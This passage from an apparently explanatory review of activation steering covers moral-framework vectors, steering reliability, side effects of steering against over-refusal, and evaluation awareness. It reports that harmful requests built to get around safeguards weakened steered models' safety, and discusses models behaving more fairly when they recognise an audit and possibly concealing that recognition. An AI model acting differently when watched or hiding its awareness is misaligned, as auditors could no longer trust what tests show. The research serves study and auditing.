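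The experiment also shows how a conventional check can fail. On four dilemmas that Xu and Sun used for development, each of three set-ups raised its own framework's score by 0.09 or 0.10 and did better than random vectors. On the eight new dilemmas, the same set-ups lowered those scores by 0.02 to 0.07.

### The share specific to one framework

The two vectors were so similar because they had most of their direction in common. One can write them as

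v_K = s + d and v_U = s − d

where s is their average and d is half their difference. If both have length r and the cosine between them is c, the squared length of d is

‖d‖² = (r² + r² − 2r²c) / 4 = r² (1 − c) / 2

so the component specific to a framework makes up (1 − c)/2 of each vector's squared length. A cosine of 0.87 gives 0.13/2, or 6.5%. The cosines in the three models were 0.85 to 0.90, and the specific component accounted for 5 to 8%. In terms of length, which is the square root, 6.5% is about a quarter. A vector of length 1 thus moves an activation by about 0.25 along the specific direction and 0.97 along the shared one.

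Xu and Sun investigated what the shared component represents. It resembled the effect of asking for an ethical framework without naming one more than the effect of adding an irrelevant paragraph as long as the framework definitions. Vectors for virtue ethics and two contract theories also contained it. They therefore describe it as a request to apply some framework. The component shared by an economic and a legal perspective had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with it, so it isn't limited to ethics.

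As a check that steering can pass the test at all, they built vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone. The cosine between these was only 0.2 to 0.5, which leaves 25 to 40% of the squared length specific to one tone. The table gives the specificity when the vectors had their natural length (that of the average difference in activations) and twice that length:

| Model | Frameworks, natural length | Tones, natural length | Frameworks, double length | Tones, double length |
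|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.28 |

At double length, the tones clearly pass in all three models, but at natural length the frameworks do almost as well as the tones. The natural-length columns are the fairer comparison because both sets of vectors come from instructions that only name the framework or tone, whereas the framework vectors in the double-length column come from instructions that also define the framework.

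The evidence that the framework vectors are interchangeable is therefore strongest for weak steering. The strengths in the main experiment were at most a sixth to a half of the natural length. With stronger vectors, several intervals were too wide to show that the specificity was below the margin, and OLMo's specificity exceeded it. Even in OLMo, the vectors didn't have the effects their names suggest, since both lowered the utilitarian score and the Kantian one lowered it more.

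### What this means for earlier moral steering

Shi's framing direction and the edits in "Where Paths Split" both come from contrasting the two frameworks directly, rather than contrasting a framework with a neutral prompt. This cancels the shared component, since v_K − v_U = 2d. Xu and Sun also tested such directions. At natural length, the directions recovered about a tenth of the effect of prompting, no more than a random vector did. At four times that length, they recovered 19 to 43%, compared with at most 13% for a random vector. Removing the shared component therefore helps, but the remaining direction steers the model much less than a prompt does.

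Xu and Sun copied the last prompt token's activations at every layer from a run with a framework instruction into a run without one. This reproduced the model's predictions for the first word of the answer but recovered at most about 2% of prompting's effect on the reasoning. The reason may be that attention heads can continue to attend to the instruction's tokens while the model writes, and editing one later token doesn't supply those tokens.

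These results don't refute the two earlier studies, which used different models and measures. Shi measured verdicts, while "Where Paths Split" edited many layers and changed which framework the answer named. But neither study steered with matched vectors for the rival frameworks and scored every answer for both, so part of their effects could come from making the model more approving or more likely to talk about ethics in general.

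The test used only three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, 32 dilemmas and no human scores. A second scoring model, Claude Opus 4.6, led to the same classifications, but its Kantian scores correlated with the first scoring model's at only 0.22 to 0.34, so the Kantian scale is noisy. Larger models might represent the two frameworks more distinctly.

### Reliability across inputs

A vector can be specific and still fail on many individual cases. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis, measured this on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviour and personality. One question, for example, offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. Braun built each vector from 250 pairs of answers, added it to Llama 2-7B-Chat, and recorded for each of 500 new questions

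effect = (logit difference with steering) − (logit difference without steering)

where the logit difference is the score of the intended answer minus that of the other answer.

The average effect was positive, but on about a third of the questions steering made the intended answer less likely. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets, and a vector with no consistent effect would give about 50%. If the effects were normally distributed, a third of them being negative would imply an average effect of only 0.43 standard deviations. A lender who checked only the average shift in approvals could miss that steering had moved many applicants in the opposite direction.

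Braun found two properties of the training activations that predicted which datasets steering would work on. The first is *directional agreement*, the average cosine between each pair's difference and the steering vector, which is the mean of those differences. If two pairs have differences (2, 1) and (2, −1), their mean is (2, 0), and its cosine with each is 0.89. If the differences are (1, 2) and (1, −2), the mean is (1, 0) and the cosine is 0.45. All four differences are equally long, but the second two mostly cancel out, so their mean is half as long and less closely aligned with each of them. In Braun's data, individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable datasets and over four times as long for the least steerable.

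The second property is how far apart the positive and negative examples lie along the steering direction, relative to their spread. This is compatible with the finding in *What Can We Actually Steer?* that the distance between the two groups was a poor predictor, because distance alone ignores the spread. Two groups whose averages are 2 apart hardly overlap if each has a standard deviation of 0.5, but mostly overlap if each has a standard deviation of 4. An engineer should therefore check both agreement and overlap before steering, since both take little compute.

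Better training prompts didn't solve the problem. Braun tried seven kinds, some with instructions or worked examples, and for each kind, steering moved the model's answers the wrong way on between 29% and 43% of questions. The same datasets tended to be difficult for every kind of prompt, and Braun suggests that a single direction can't represent some behaviours well. The individual questions that moved the wrong way were much less consistent, so repeating a test with a second vector could show which failures are stable. These results come from one 2023 model, steered at a single layer on multiple-choice questions, and the problem may be larger or smaller in newer models.

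### Side effects

A reliable steering vector can still have harmful side effects. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) divides these into three kinds. *General* side effects are losses in fluency or unrelated abilities. *Control* side effects are changes in closely related behaviour that should stay the same. The third kind is a breakdown in that related behaviour that appears only on unusual inputs. Goyal and Daumé call the absence of such breakdowns *robust specificity*.

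They steered four models to reduce *over-refusal*, which is rejecting harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The models still had to refuse harmful requests, and the training examples included refusals of this kind. The table shows the results in percent, before and after steering with the difference of means. GSM8K tests school mathematics.

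| Model | Harmless requests answered | MMLU | GSM8K | Safety on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 84 → 92 | 55 → 48 | 45 → 50 | 97 → 93 |
| Qwen 7B | 84 → 94 | 62 → 59 | 19 → 18 | 88 → 86 |
| Llama 3B | 68 → 100 | 49 → 50 | 31 → 32 | 95 → 87 |
| Gemma 2B | 63 → 81 | 29 → 29 | 0 → 0 | 92 → 96 |

Goyal and Daumé conclude that steering largely preserved general abilities. That seems right for most combinations of model and method, but the evidence is uneven. Llama 8B's MMLU score fell by 7 points, and although they did not find the fall statistically significant, that doesn't show it is negligible. An equivalence margin like Xu and Sun's would be a better way to test that. Gemma's results can't show whether steering did damage, because before steering the model scored 0% on GSM8K (mostly for ignoring the required answer format) and close to guessing on MMLU. One other method,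 which trains the vector directly on example answers, cut Qwen's MMLU score from 62% to 33%.

Steering mostly preserved the models' safety on ordinary harmful requests, partly because Goyal and Daumé chose the steering strength that best separated harmless from harmful requests. Safety weakened in all four models when the harmful requests were designed to get around safeguards. Such requests had activations close to those of harmless ones, so a vector that encouraged answers to harmless requests affected them too. Similarly, steering a model to rely more on documents in its prompt made it more easily distracted by irrelevant or misleading text, though it could still answer from memory when it had no document.

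For a loan model, the related behaviour includes its other criteria. Suppose that a high debt ratio lowers the approval rate by 10 percentage points before an edit meant to increase the weight on debt, and by 15 afterwards. If the effect of a low income also rises from 8 to 12 points, both criteria have become 1.5 times as strong, and the edit has probably made the model stricter about finances in general. To apply the competing-target test, the lender would build a second edit for income in the same way and compare how much debt matters under each edit. The lender should also repeat the counterfactual pairs for religion, gender and writing style, and compare the overall approval rate before and after the edit.

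These checks need realistic prompts as well as short, simple ones, because the short ones could miss a vector's side effects, as they missed the hiring gaps that Karvonen and Marks found.

### When the model recognises a test

Every check so far assumes that a model behaves the same in a test as in normal use. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, could make this assumption false. For example, a hiring model might treat applicants more evenly when a prompt looks like an audit. A vector meant to increase fairness could then work by strengthening the model's recognition of a test, and the gap in how it treats different groups would return once it received ordinary applications.

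In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for this recognition in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts, each presenting the same task once as a real user's request and once as part of an evaluation. The direction distinguished ordinary user conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer of every model, while random directions stayed near 0.5. The conversations and benchmark questions also differ in topic and style, which may account for part of the AUC, although the matched training pairs make this less likely.

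The models seldom mentioned being tested. Another model, GPT-5.4, rated their outputs from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (changing the answer because of it), and at least 93.9% of each model's outputs received a 0. The activations hardly predicted which outputs would mention a test, with a correlation below 0.19 in every model, roughly the same as for random directions. A low rate of such remarks is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't recognised the test.

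The results depend heavily on the rating instructions. With a looser 0–100 scale, the same judge found signs of awareness in 57 to 67% of outputs from the fully trained Olmo models, but with the stricter scale it found them in 3 to 6%. Heidari and colleagues read a sample of the disagreements and found that most of the outputs discussed the role or instructions in the prompt without mentioning a test.

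Steering towards the "evaluation" side raised the average rating by about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. In Qwen3-32B the effect was irregular, and strong steering sometimes produced empty answers. Steering the other way did not consistently lower the ratings, since they were already near zero. The experiment shows that a vector can make models write about being tested, but not that it can stop them from recognising a test. Heidari and colleagues report no random-vector control for steering, and their strongest vectors were as long as a typical activation, so some of the effect may come from disturbing the model's activations in general.

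Suppressing evaluation awareness is still an attractive way to estimate how a model behaves in normal use, and Xu and Sun mention it as a case that needs their test. If a loan model becomes less even-handed after an auditor subtracts an awareness vector, it may have been even-handed only because it recognized the audit. But the vector may also represent caution, formality or attention to rules, and removing any of these could change which loans the model approves.

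Comparison vectors can help show whether steering changed the named criterion. One of the paired openings contrasts "a real user" with "an AI evaluator", so the resulting vector may partly encode whether the other party is an AI. An auditor could similarly build a second vector from prompts about an AI customer and a third from prompts about a strict manager. If subtracting these vectors changes the approvals as much as subtracting the original does, the change isn't evidence of how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it. Prompts that state plainly whether a case is real or a test can serve as the positive control. Scoring awareness from the text would help little because the ratings start near zero and can barely fall. The auditor could instead ask the model after each verdict whether the case was a test, though a model that conceals its awareness might not answer truthfully.
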